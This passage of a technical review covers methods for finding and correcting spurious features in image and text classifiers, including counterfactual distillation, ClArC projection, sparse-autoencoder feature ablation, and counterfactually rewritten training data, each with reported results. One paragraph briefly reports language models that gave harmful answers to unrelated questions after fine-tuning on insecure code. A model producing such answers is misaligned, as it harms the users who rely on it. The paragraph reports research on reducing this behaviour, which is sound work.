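Plumb and colleagues also tried SPIRE on skin lesions with coloured patches, using automatic outlines of the patches. Average precision on balanced data rose from 71.0 to 76.4, but that test included edited images because there were too few real malignant lesions with patches. They could use real photographs to measure the gap between benign lesions with and without patches, which shrank by 39%.

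### Leaving out the expert

*ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) automated the whole process. A captioning model describes each picture, and a language model lists the objects and the background in the caption. Editing software then removes the objects one at a time or replaces the background. If an edit makes the classifier fail, ASPIRE treats the removed object or replaced background as a possible spurious feature. It then fine-tunes an image generator on these edited pictures to make new training images. The fine-tuning is necessary because a generator prompted for a dog sled without a dog usually includes the dog anyway.

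Worst-group accuracy rose by 1.2 to 37.5 points across four datasets and nine training methods. The largest gain was on Hard ImageNet, where accuracy with ordinary training rose from 12.6% to 50.1%. The training set for Hard ImageNet has no exceptions to its spurious correlations. On Waterbirds, the gain with ordinary training was 4.3 points.

With this approach, a classifier can also fail because an edit removed something relevant. ASPIRE prompts the language model to leave out the labelled object, but nobody checks whether the other objects are relevant to the label. For medical images, an expert has to decide this, and an ordinary caption probably wouldn't mention the relevant details.

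### Follicles and the problem of size

SPIRE needs an object that software can add or remove, so it can't handle a feature such as size. Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) had this problem in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* when they tried to automate a safety test for chemicals. The test involves counting follicles, the structures that contain egg cells, in rat ovaries. A primordial follicle has a single ring of granulosa cells around the egg cell, while a growing follicle has more layers.

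Their model was accurate, but its LRP maps did not highlight the extra layers or show what the model used instead. Counterfactual images for a classifier trained on the same follicles were more informative. The image generator turned a primordial follicle into a growing one simply by making it larger.

Growing follicles do tend to be larger, but size doesn't determine the type. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, give the number of images in each group:

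| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Primordial | 776 | 155 |
| Growing | 117 | 459 |

A rule that labels every small follicle primordial and every large one growing classifies 776 + 459 of the 1,507 images correctly, or 82%. But these images make up only two of the four groups, and the rule misclassifies every image in the other two, so its accuracy averaged over the four groups is 50%, no better than guessing. The experiments below use this average group accuracy as their main measure.

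### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

Both papers correct the model with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which a teacher, ideally a human expert, passes on knowledge to the faulty model, called the student. Each round has five steps:

1. **Generate.** For each image, an image generator makes a counterfactual image that changes the student's prediction. The 2023 version continues until the student is 80% confident in the new class, because images that only just change the prediction would teach the student little.
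2. **Judge.** The teacher compares the two images and decides whether the core feature has changed enough to change the true class. If so, the image is a true counterfactual. If the student changed its answer for some other reason, it is a false one.
3. **Relabel.** A false counterfactual gets the original image's label and joins the training set. The 2023 version also added true counterfactuals, with their new label. Later versions discard them because, as Delzer and Bender explain, they usually fall into groups that are already large.
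4. **Retrain.** The developer fine-tunes the student on the enlarged training set or trains a new model on it.
5. **Measure.** The teacher judges counterfactuals made from the validation images, which gives the feedback accuracy described below.

Suppose the generator enlarges a small primordial follicle and the student now classifies it as growing. The expert sees that it still has one ring of cells and judges the counterfactual false. The image is added to the training set as a large primordial follicle, a group that had only 155 images. A growing follicle that the generator has shrunk is likewise added to the group of small growing follicles, which had 117.

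The expert only has to say whether the new image shows a primordial or a growing follicle, which pathologists do routinely. They don't have to suspect that the model relies on size, mark a region or know anything about machine learning. Their answers can correct the model and can also reveal the spurious feature, because the expert sees what the generator changed.

CFKD also works when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation, since the generator can create them. Last-layer retraining and Group DRO need real examples from every group.

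### Feedback accuracy as a stopping rule

The developer needs to know when to stop, and ordinary validation accuracy is no guide if the validation images contain the same spurious correlation. CFKD uses the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true:

$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{N_{\text{true}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

If 20 of 100 counterfactuals change the cell layers and the other 80 change only the size, feedback accuracy is 20%. As the student comes to rely on the cell layers, the generator has to change them to change the student's prediction, so feedback accuracy rises. The developer runs a fixed number of rounds and keeps the student with the highest feedback accuracy.

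In the 2023 paper, Bender and colleagues tested this on CelebA pictures in which brightness always matched hair colour. As CFKD corrected the model, accuracy on test data without this link rose along with feedback accuracy, while validation accuracy fell. On images of bowel cancer tissue, feedback accuracy peaked at the same time as test accuracy, but validation accuracy did not.

However, the measure depends on the generator. If the generator can't change some spurious feature, the student could rely on that feature and still get a high score.

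### How CFKD compares with other methods

The 2025 paper compared CFKD with six alternatives on five datasets. In Squares, the label is the brightness of a small square and the spurious feature is the brightness of the background. In Smiling, the spurious feature is the opacity of a copyright tag, and in Blond hair it is gender. In Tumour tissue (the Camelyon17 dataset), it is the hospital, which affects the colour of the images. These four datasets had 1,000 images each, and about 2% of the images were exceptions to the spurious correlation. The table gives average group accuracy in per cent.

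| Method | Follicles | Squares | Smiling | Blond hair | Tumour tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 65.9 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 |
| Random edits by a diffusion model | 65.9 | 54.9 | 63.1 | 72.7 | 55.3 |
| Group DRO | 79.2 | 61.3 | 56.3 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 73.3 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 77.5 | 71.9 |
| P-ClArC | 76.6 | 78.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 72.1 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.8 | 78.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 81.3 |
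| CFKD | 83.9 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 |

CFKD performed best on every dataset except Tumour tissue, where RR-ClArC did better. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to a concept inside the model. The random edits used the same diffusion model as CFKD's generator but did not target the student's weaknesses. They helped on only two datasets, and much less than CFKD did, so adding generated images alone doesn't explain CFKD's results.

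The follicle result is less certain than it appears in the table. Delzer and Bender, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, report the same 83.9% for CFKD but 72.5% for the uncorrected model and 82.7% for last-layer retraining. By these figures, CFKD gained 11.4 points instead of 18 and beat last-layer retraining by 1.2. They tested on a tenth of the images, so the smallest group had about 12, and one image in that group changes the average by about two points. Last-layer retraining did better than CFKD in the worst group, with 70.8% compared to 66.7%.

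CFKD's advantage was clearer when exceptions were very rare. In Delzer and Bender's other tests, each of the smallest groups had eight training images, so last-layer retraining had few examples to learn from. CFKD was the best of five methods in six of their nine tests, including the follicles. But in a version of Tumour tissue where only one of the two classes was skewed towards one hospital, it left average group accuracy at 75.4% and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

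### Who did the judging

Most of the 2025 experiments, including the main ones, used an oracle instead of a human expert. The oracle was a second model trained on data without the spurious correlation. The paper mentions a human teacher only for a separate test on Squares. Delzer and Bender also used an oracle. An oracle makes experiments repeatable and can judge thousands of images, but a developer who had one could use it in place of the student.

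An oracle may also make CFKD look better than a person would, because the oracle here was a model that had already learned the task from better data. Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was instead at a disadvantage, because several of the other methods received perfect group labels. CFKD improved even students whose training data had no planted spurious correlation. The oracle may have been passing on what it had learned from its additional data, though Bender and colleagues think it was correcting other, unknown spurious features.

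The separate test compared four teachers on a version of Squares with a weaker spurious correlation:

- The **oracle** improved the student most.
- A **human**, using a simple interface with the two images and two buttons, also improved it.
- A **mask-based program**, which checked whether the changes fell on the core feature, improved it too.
- A **random teacher**, which accepted or rejected each counterfactual by chance, reduced the student to guessing.

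The random teacher is a form of placebo feedback, and its failure confirms that the teacher's judgements matter. But it is a harsh control because it adds wrong labels. For example, it would sometimes add an image of a follicle with several new layers of cells and label it primordial.

The best evidence from human teaching on the follicle images comes from the 2023 paper, whose authors judged 100 counterfactuals in each of three rounds. Before this feedback, the generator changed a follicle's size to change the prediction. Afterwards, it tried to remove granulosa cells from growing follicles. The authors had no unbiased test set on which to measure accuracy, so the evidence is limited to changes in a few example images, which is weaker than a test score.

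### When the generator is too weak

CFKD depends heavily on the image generator. Bender and colleagues repeated three of their 2025 tests with older generators instead of their own smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE). These included DiME, by Jeanneret and colleagues, and FastDiME, a faster version of it. The table again gives average group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No correction | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
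|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Tumour tissue | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

Only SCE worked on all three datasets. On Tumour tissue, ACE did not improve the student, and the other two methods made it worse. Bender and colleagues blame generators that favour changes to small areas, fail to reach the target class, or keep producing the same kind of change. Favouring small areas may be why ACE succeeded with the small copyright tag but failed with the background in Squares.

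A generator can also change the prediction by adding faint noise that no person would notice. To prevent this, SCE follows the gradients of a smoothed copy of the student. Without the smoothing, only about 2% of its attempts changed the prediction, according to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025).

SCE is slow, and it creates a lot of work for a human teacher. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, so an expert replacing the oracle would have had to judge 4,000 pairs. Tasks with many classes would need even more, because each counterfactual tests a change from one class to only one other class.

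Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, reduce both the computing time and the teacher's work. Their generator changes one learned feature at a time and is up to 2,000 times faster than the best earlier methods. The teacher looks at a few examples of each kind of change and makes one decision for all of them. In a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars, this showed that the classifier relied on views along a railway track. Correcting it raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. One decision per kind of change is enough only if each learned feature has a single meaning. If a feature mixed the size of a follicle with its cell layers, no single decision about that feature would be right.

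## Suppressing an unwanted concept inside the model

An expert can't draw a mask around the brightness of an X-ray or the colour of a hospital's tissue stain, because these features affect every pixel. But a model that relies on such a feature has to represent it internally, so a developer can try to find that representation and suppress it. The expert only has to sort some example images by whether they contain the feature.

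### A concept as a direction

Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, called activations, which are the coordinates of a point. If adding a coloured patch moves this point in roughly the same direction for every image, that direction represents the patch.

The linear classifier behind Kim and colleagues' concept scores finds the direction that best detects a concept, which may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Suppose neuron A responds to both the patch and overall brightness, while neuron B responds only to brightness. The best patch detector subtracts B from A, so the classifier's direction is (1, −1). But adding a patch changes only neuron A, so it moves the activations along (1, 0).

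Pahde and colleagues instead use the covariance between the activations $h_i$ and a label $t_i$, which is 1 for images with the feature and 0 for the others:

$$v \propto \sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(t_i - \bar t)$$

The concept's direction runs from the average image without the feature to the average image with it. Delzer and Bender explain that all the images should come from the same class. If the images with patches were all benign and those without were all malignant, the direction would also include the difference between benign and malignant lesions.

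*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde et al., 2023) checked such directions by adding known features to images and measuring how the activations changed. In the VGG-16 network, the covariance directions had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change (1 means the same direction), while directions from linear classifiers and similar regression methods scored below 0.6. Attribution maps for the added features looked equally good for all of these directions, so a map can highlight the right pixels even when the direction is inaccurate.

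Developers can estimate the direction better if they can edit the feature into images. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, added a green box to pictures of birds and compared each picture with its edited copy. The covariance direction from these pairs had a similarity of 0.82 with the actual change, compared with 0.56 when they used ordinary training images. For artificial reflections on skin-lesion photographs, the figures were 0.62 and 0.47.

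### Projecting the direction out

If $v$ has unit length, $v^\top h$ measures how far an activation $h$ extends along it. Projection subtracts that part:

$$h' = h - v\,v^\top h$$

Suppose a skin-lesion model has two neurons, one that responds to an irregular border and one that responds to a patch. An irregular lesion with a patch gives $h = (2, 3)$. If the developer has the correct direction, $v = (0, 1)$, projecting it out of $h$ gives $(2, 0)$, which is what the same lesion would give without a patch.

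Now suppose the estimate is wrong and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $v^\top h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$, and

$$h' = (2, 3) - 3.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.16,\ 0.12)$$

Projection has removed the evidence of an irregular border along with the patch. The same lesion without a patch goes from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.28, -0.96)$, so projection also weakens the evidence in an image that needed no correction. The two results differ, so the patch can still affect the prediction.

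Even an accurate direction causes this problem if the network represents the spurious feature and a core feature in overlapping directions. Theoretical work has shown that projection can remove core features.

### Class artifact compensation

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* introduced a family of correction methods called class artifact compensation, or ClArC. The projective version, P-ClArC, moves each activation to a typical value for images without the feature, instead of to zero:

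$$h' = h - v\,v^\top (h - z)$$

Here $z$ is the average activation of images without the feature. If the patch neuron averages 0.5 on those images, the lesion at $(2, 3)$ moves to $(2, 0.5)$. The developer inserts this step as an extra layer and doesn't have to retrain the network. A second version, A-ClArC, instead adds the feature to activations during further training, so that the feature no longer helps predict the class.

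The researchers tested P-ClArC on a model that associated coloured patches with benign moles. Adding the patch direction to the activations at an intermediate layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and projection raised it back to 0.96. This recovery is weaker evidence than it appears, because projection removes the same vector the researchers had just added. Projection even raised the probability from 0.38 to 0.83 when they used raw pixels, where the estimated direction did not represent the patch properly. Attribution maps for a few unedited photographs are better evidence. They show the model relying less on the patches and more on the moles after projection at a deeper layer.

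Projection can go wrong, as it did with a classifier of men's and women's faces. The classifier used shirt collars as evidence that a face was male, so the researchers estimated a collar direction from pictures of men with and without collars. The direction also seems to have captured visible ears, probably because they often appeared alongside collars. Projection overcorrected, lowering the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.40. It also did not reliably reduce the influence of collars in pictures of women, which were not used to estimate the direction.

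As placebo feedback, the researchers also projected out random directions in a model trained on coloured digits. This greatly reduced accuracy, while projecting out the estimated colour directions improved accuracy on coloured test images.

### Penalising the direction instead

P-ClArC can suppress a feature, but without further training the network can't learn to use anything else. Dreyer and colleagues' method, RR-ClArC, fine-tunes the network with an added penalty:

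$$\lambda\,\big(\nabla_h f(h) \cdot v\big)^2$$

This penalty resembles the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, but it applies to a direction in the activations rather than to marked pixels. The penalty is zero if a small step along $v$ leaves the output $f$ unchanged. The developer has to freeze the layers that produce $h$, since training could otherwise change which direction represents the feature.

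Three of the four tests used artificially added features: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a nearly invisible message hidden in the pixel values of skin-lesion images, and a timestamp on photographs of tench, a type of fish. The fourth used CelebA, where people with blond hair rarely wear collars. The table gives the accuracy of the EfficientNet-B0 network, first on images without the feature and then on images with it.

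| Method | X-rays: brightness | Skin lesions: hidden message | ImageNet: timestamp | CelebA: collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.2 / 44.3 | 84.2 / 62.9 | 73.9 / 53.2 | 96.6 / 58.3 |
| Input gradients | 78.4 / 49.6 | 83.1 / 68.7 | 73.9 / 59.1 | 95.4 / 75.6 |
| P-ClArC | 65.2 / 35.1 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 96.8 / 55.0 |
| A-ClArC | 78.0 / 54.2 | 77.7 / 72.8 | 71.4 / 69.9 | 96.7 / 60.6 |
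| RR-ClArC | 77.6 / 70.3 | 78.7 / 75.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 | 92.0 / 77.6 |

The input-gradient penalty did little about brightness, as expected, since the mask has to cover the whole image. P-ClArC reduced the skin-lesion model's accuracy on ordinary images from 84.2% to 19.7%. But the result depends heavily on the network. On VGG-16, P-ClArC raised accuracy on the brightened X-rays from 49.8% to 77.4%, close to RR-ClArC's 77.7%. Dreyer and colleagues tested three networks on all four datasets, and RR-ClArC was the best or joint best on images with the feature in all 12 cases. It sometimes lowered accuracy on images without the feature by several points.

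RR-ClArC can also correct one class without changing the others. A timestamp shouldn't count as evidence for a tench, but similar digits are useful for recognising a digital clock. P-ClArC and A-ClArC lowered accuracy on digital clocks and other classes that depend on related features. Penalising only the "tench" output avoided this drop.

### Correcting only when a condition holds

Bareeva and colleagues keep the projection but apply it only to some images. Suppose a model recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Projecting out the hurdle direction might also remove stripes, which the model needs to recognise zebras. Their method, R-ClArC, first runs the model normally and then checks a condition, such as one of these:

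- The model has predicted a class that the spurious feature is known to affect, such as "horse".
- A separate detector finds the feature in the image.
- An attribution method shows that the feature influenced this prediction.
- An expert has looked at the explanation and asked for a correction.

If the condition holds, the method projects the direction out and runs the remaining layers again. Otherwise, it keeps the original prediction. In tests on synthetic birds and skin lesions, Bareeva and colleagues found that this reduced the harm from projection while keeping reliance on the spurious features low. But if a detector misses a faint patch, the error remains uncorrected, and asking an expert about every prediction is practical only where experts already review each case.

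### When examples are scarce

Delzer and Bender independently tested P-ClArC and RR-ClArC under harder conditions. In most of their tests, each of the smallest groups had only eight training images and two validation images. P-ClArC, followed by some fine-tuning, still raised average group accuracy in all nine tests. RR-ClArC usually raised it more but failed on one version of the tumour-tissue data. Neither did as well overall as training on counterfactual images.

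Both methods depend on someone labelling which images contain the feature. When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to label follicles as small or large, RR-ClArC's average group accuracy fell from 79.8% with the true labels to 68.8%, below the uncorrected model's 72.5%. P-ClArC scored 78.3% with the SpRAy labels and 76.6% with the true ones, so noise in choosing the settings may matter as much as the labels.

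For the follicles, for example, P-ClArC did best on the validation images with a direction from a linear classifier, and it then scored 76.6% on the test images. With the covariance direction and otherwise identical settings, it would have scored 81.1%. The best layer is also hard to guess. For the squares with a light or dark background, it was immediately after the first convolutional layer, as one might expect for such a simple feature. For hair colour, it differed between two versions of the same dataset.

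Neither method works if the correlation is perfect in every class, because estimating the direction requires at least one class that has examples both with and without the feature. A developer could create the missing examples by editing images, but only for features that software can edit.

### Describing the direction in words

CLIP represents images and phrases in the same space, so it can be used to estimate a direction without example images. It can classify a bird by checking whether the picture is closer to "a photo of a waterbird" or "a photo of a landbird". *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) also estimates the spurious direction from a phrase, such as "a photo with a water background".

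They shift the image's representation instead of projecting it. For an image with background $a$, they compute

$$h' = h - \lambda_a v_a$$

where $v_a$ is the phrase's direction, scaled to unit length, and $\lambda_a$ is the average of $v_a^\top h$ over images with that background. All images with the same background move by the same amount, so the differences between them remain. In the skin-lesion example, an irregular lesion and a smooth one, both with patches, might have activations of $(2, 3)$ and $(0, 3)$. Projection along the inaccurate direction shrinks the difference in the border neuron from 2 to 1.28, while a shift leaves it at 2.

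The table compares the worst-group accuracy of this method with that of RoboShot, an earlier method that uses projection. The results are for a large CLIP model on Waterbirds and a biomedical version of CLIP on the other two datasets.

| Method | Waterbirds | Skin lesions | COVID-19 X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.9% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| Projection (RoboShot) | 45.2% | 53.3% | 32.8% |
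| Shift, with the model's guess of the spurious feature | 61.6% | 61.1% | 50.2% |
| Shift, with the true spurious feature | 78.8% | 65.9% | 52.2% |

The last row needs a label for the background or patch in every test image, while in the row above it CLIP predicts that label. RoboShot gets its descriptions of spurious features from a language model, so the type of correction may not explain the whole difference. Lu and colleagues also found that the shift with predicted labels didn't help a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on Waterbirds (34.1%, compared with 35.4% uncorrected). They suspect that the spurious direction for text didn't match the one for images, so an expert who describes a feature in words should check that the direction fits real images.

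### Models built from named concepts

Developers can avoid searching for directions by building a model with explicit concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to predict a list of named concepts from an image and then predict the label from that list alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. A radiologist who sees that the model has wrongly detected a bone spur can correct that value, and the model immediately updates its prediction.

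This corrects one image. If a concept should never affect the label, the developer can remove it from the list and retrain the final part of the model. However, this approach requires concept labels for training, and the part that predicts the concepts can itself rely on spurious correlations. A model might infer "webbed feet" from water in the background, and the list of concepts would still look reasonable to an expert.

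*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) lets experts correct a model with rules about objects and their properties. One part of the model lists the objects in a picture with their shape, size, colour and material, and another predicts the class from this list. In one test, a class consists of scenes with a large cube and a large cylinder, but the cube is always grey in the training images. A mask can't separate the grey from the cube, but an expert can state that grey should not matter for this class, and training then penalises reliance on that entry in the list. This improved accuracy on cubes of other colours. The method depends on the first part of the model recognising objects reliably, which is much easier for computer-generated shapes than for medical images.

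### Language models

A neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so experts can't judge neurons one by one. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses each of the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. People can often tell what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

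In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues use these features in a correction method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using training data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. SHIFT then works as follows:

1. Estimate how much each feature influences the classifier's answer, and keep the most influential ones.
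2. Have a person read the passages that activate each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the profession. A feature that responds to "she" is not, but one that responds to words about hospitals is.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting them to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data with those features still ablated.

This removed most of the classifier's reliance on gender, and retraining improved the classifier further. Ablating randomly chosen features made almost no difference, so the choice of features mattered. Unlike ClArC, SHIFT doesn't need examples that break the spurious correlation, because the person supplies the information that gender is irrelevant. The person can still misjudge a feature if it also responds to something useful that doesn't appear in its strongest examples.

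Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses such judgements before the model has learned the wrong rule. The researchers find directions that may affect what the model learns from the new data, and read text that activates them to choose the unwanted ones. Throughout fine-tuning, they project out the unwanted directions, so the model has to fit the data in some other way. They then remove the projection, and the finished model runs normally.

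The researchers tested concept ablation on multiple-choice tasks in which a spurious feature always agreed with the right answer during training, and on models that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. It cut the harmful answers about tenfold without hurting performance on the fine-tuning task. The method can only block concepts that appear in the directions the researchers inspect, so a model could still learn the wrong rule through a direction they overlooked.

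## Correcting text models with marked words and written explanations

In Decoy MNIST, an expert can mark the grey patch as irrelevant in every image, because it never affects which digit the image shows. Few words are irrelevant in every text. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, give the example of two texts containing the word "black". One is a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa, and the other is a post on the social network Gab that calls black people backward. A classifier built on BERT labelled both as hate speech. The word doesn't make the first text hateful, but in the second it shows that the insult is aimed at a group, so an expert who marks "black" as irrelevant everywhere is partly wrong.

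Hate-speech classifiers give such identity words too much weight partly because of how researchers collect the training data. Hate speech is rare, so researchers search for it with keywords or on sites where it is common. In the resulting data, a post that names a group is unusually likely to attack that group.

### Penalising marked words

Kennedy and colleagues picked 25 identity words from the features that a simple word-counting classifier relied on most. They then trained BERT on 24,353 Gab posts, 2,027 of them hateful, with a penalty on the importance of those words:

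$$L = L' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

Here $L'$ is the usual classification loss, $S$ is the list of words, $x$ is the post, and $\phi(w)$ is the importance of word $w$. The same list is used for every post, whereas each image needs its own mask.

The method computes $\phi(w)$ with sampling and occlusion (SOC), which replaces the words around $w$ with alternatives from a language model, measures how much the "hate" score drops when $w$ is hidden, and averages the drop over many such contexts. If "black" raises one model's score by 2 in every context, its importance is 2 and the penalty is 4. If it raises another model's score by 2 only next to an insult, and one sampled context in 20 contains an insult, its importance is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.01. The penalty therefore discourages a model from reacting to the word itself but leaves it largely free to use the word in combination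 with others. Plain occlusion, a simpler version, hides the word only in the original post, so it would heavily penalise the second model for recognising a real attack.

The researchers tested the classifiers on other Gab posts and on 12,500 New York Times articles containing the identity words. They assumed that none of the articles were hateful, apart from quotations. They repeated the experiment with posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, using 10 of the words and 5,000 articles. The table gives percentages averaged over ten runs.

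| Method | Gab: F1 | Gab: accuracy on articles | Stormfront: F1 | Stormfront: accuracy on articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Deleting the words | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Occlusion penalty | 64.1 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

With the stronger SOC penalty, the Gab classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the articles instead of 22%. Deleting the words did about as well on the articles but reduced accuracy more on the Gab posts. The F1 gains from the weaker penalty are smaller than the usual variation between runs, so there is good evidence that the penalty reduces false alarms but only weak evidence that it improves detection. A classifier that never flagged anything would get every article right, so the article results have to be read together with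 the Gab results. The comparison also doesn't include a penalty on 25 random words, which would show how much the choice of words mattered.

### Disabling learned features

A word list only covers the words an expert thinks of. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, instead show people what a classifier has learned. Their small convolutional networks had 30 learned features, each of which responds to certain phrases of two to four words. FIND displays the phrases that activate a feature as a word cloud, and ten crowd workers say which class the phrases suggest. If the majority's answer doesn't match the way the network uses the feature, the developer disables it:

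$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)\,f + b\big)$$

Here $f$ holds the feature values, $W$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of the last layer, and $Q$ is a matrix of ones. Setting a column of $Q$ to zero disconnects one feature from the prediction. The developer then retrains the last layer on the original data. SHIFT later applied the same idea to the features of a sparse autoencoder.

On the 20 Newsgroups posts about atheism and Christianity, the workers' answers led to disabling about 14 of the 30 features. The network had used people's names, such as Keith and Gregg, as some of its evidence for atheism. The F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected.

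FIND did worse on a classifier of abusive language that tended to flag harmless texts about women. Disabling the 12 features that the workers rejected made the gender bias larger. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases like "these girls are terrible", which are both abusive and about women, so the workers had reasonably judged them relevant. One annotator then disabled every feature involving a gendered word, 18 on average. This reduced the bias but also lowered the F1 score by 4%, since disabling a feature that combines an insult with the group it targets removes both.

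The method also takes more work as networks grow. BERT has 768 features before its last layer, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggest inspecting larger components instead.

### Rewriting texts to change the label

CAIPI's counterexamples alter something irrelevant and keep the label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, instead asked crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the label changed from negative to positive or the reverse, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

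Suppose "horror" appears mostly in negative reviews. When a worker edits a negative review of a horror film to make it positive, they keep the word because it doesn't indicate whether the film is good. The training set now contains "horror" once with each label, so the word no longer predicts either label. The worker doesn't need to know that "horror" is a spurious feature or that the model uses it.

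The table shows BERT's accuracy, in per cent, after training on the same number of reviews with and without rewritten ones.

| Training reviews | Original film reviews | Rewritten film reviews | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,400 original | 90.2 | 86.1 | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten | 88.5 | 95.1 | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |

Training with the rewritten reviews lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on the original kind of review and raised it by about four or five points on texts from other sources. Simpler models had relied more on the spurious words. A linear classifier's accuracy on rewritten reviews rose from 54.3% to 87.3%. Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost $0.65.

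### Why the gains did not carry over

Kaushik and colleagues also collected rewritten sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared these with ordinary pairs by training RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 8,300 of each and testing it on MultiNLI. The rewritten pairs gave no better results than the ordinary ones. Adding them to the 1,700 original pairs helped, but so would any new data, and writing a new pair takes about as long as rewriting an old one. The rewritten set was also less varied, with about 70% as many distinct four-word phrases.

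In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) explain why rewriting can even do harm. Rewriting stops "horror" from predicting the label, but it does the same to any core feature the editor leaves unchanged. For example, suppose a picture caption about a woman's two children eating pizza is paired with the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something." An editor can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears with both labels, so the model learns to ignore it, even though changing it to "three" would also have created a contradiction.

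To test this, they trained RoBERTa on pairs that editors had changed only by inserting words. It scored 79.3% on new pairs edited in the same way, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on ordinary pairs. On pairs edited by adding or removing a negation, it scored 55.0%, while the model trained on ordinary pairs scored 69.3%. Including more types of edit in the training data improved accuracy on MultiNLI even when the amount of data stayed the same.

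Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit. With all types of edit included, the rewritten data raised BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. The edits also strengthened an existing spurious correlation by increasing the share of contradictions among sentences with words like "not". On MultiNLI pairs that contain such a word but aren't contradictions, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

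Film reviews may suit the method better than sentence pairs because their labels depend on a fairly small set of opinion words, and editors are likely to cover most of them.

The same problem occurs with identity words. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained BERT with and without rewritten posts to detect hate speech and sexism. They tested it on tweets containing identity or gendered words, and on HateCheck, a set of deliberately difficult test cases.

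| Test | F1, without → with rewritten posts | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech: tweets | 0.60 → 0.65 | 36% → 43% |
| Sexism: tweets | 0.57 → 0.65 | 16% → 37% |
| Hate speech: HateCheck | 0.67 → 0.88 | 24% → 8% |
| Sexism: HateCheck | 0.49 → 0.53 | 32% → 49% |

Overall scores rose in all four tests, but false alarms also rose in three. The easiest way to make a sexist post harmless is often to replace the gendered word, and a model trained on such edits learns to associate that word with sexism. Most of the hate-speech edits changed emotional words instead, which Sen and colleagues think explains why false alarms didn't rise in the fourth test. After training on those edits, the model no longer flagged sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims". The trained models also missed fewer hateful and sexist posts, so some of the extra false alarms may come from flagging more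 posts overall. Still, an expert who wants to correct a model's reaction to identity words should tell editors to keep those words and change what the post says about the group.

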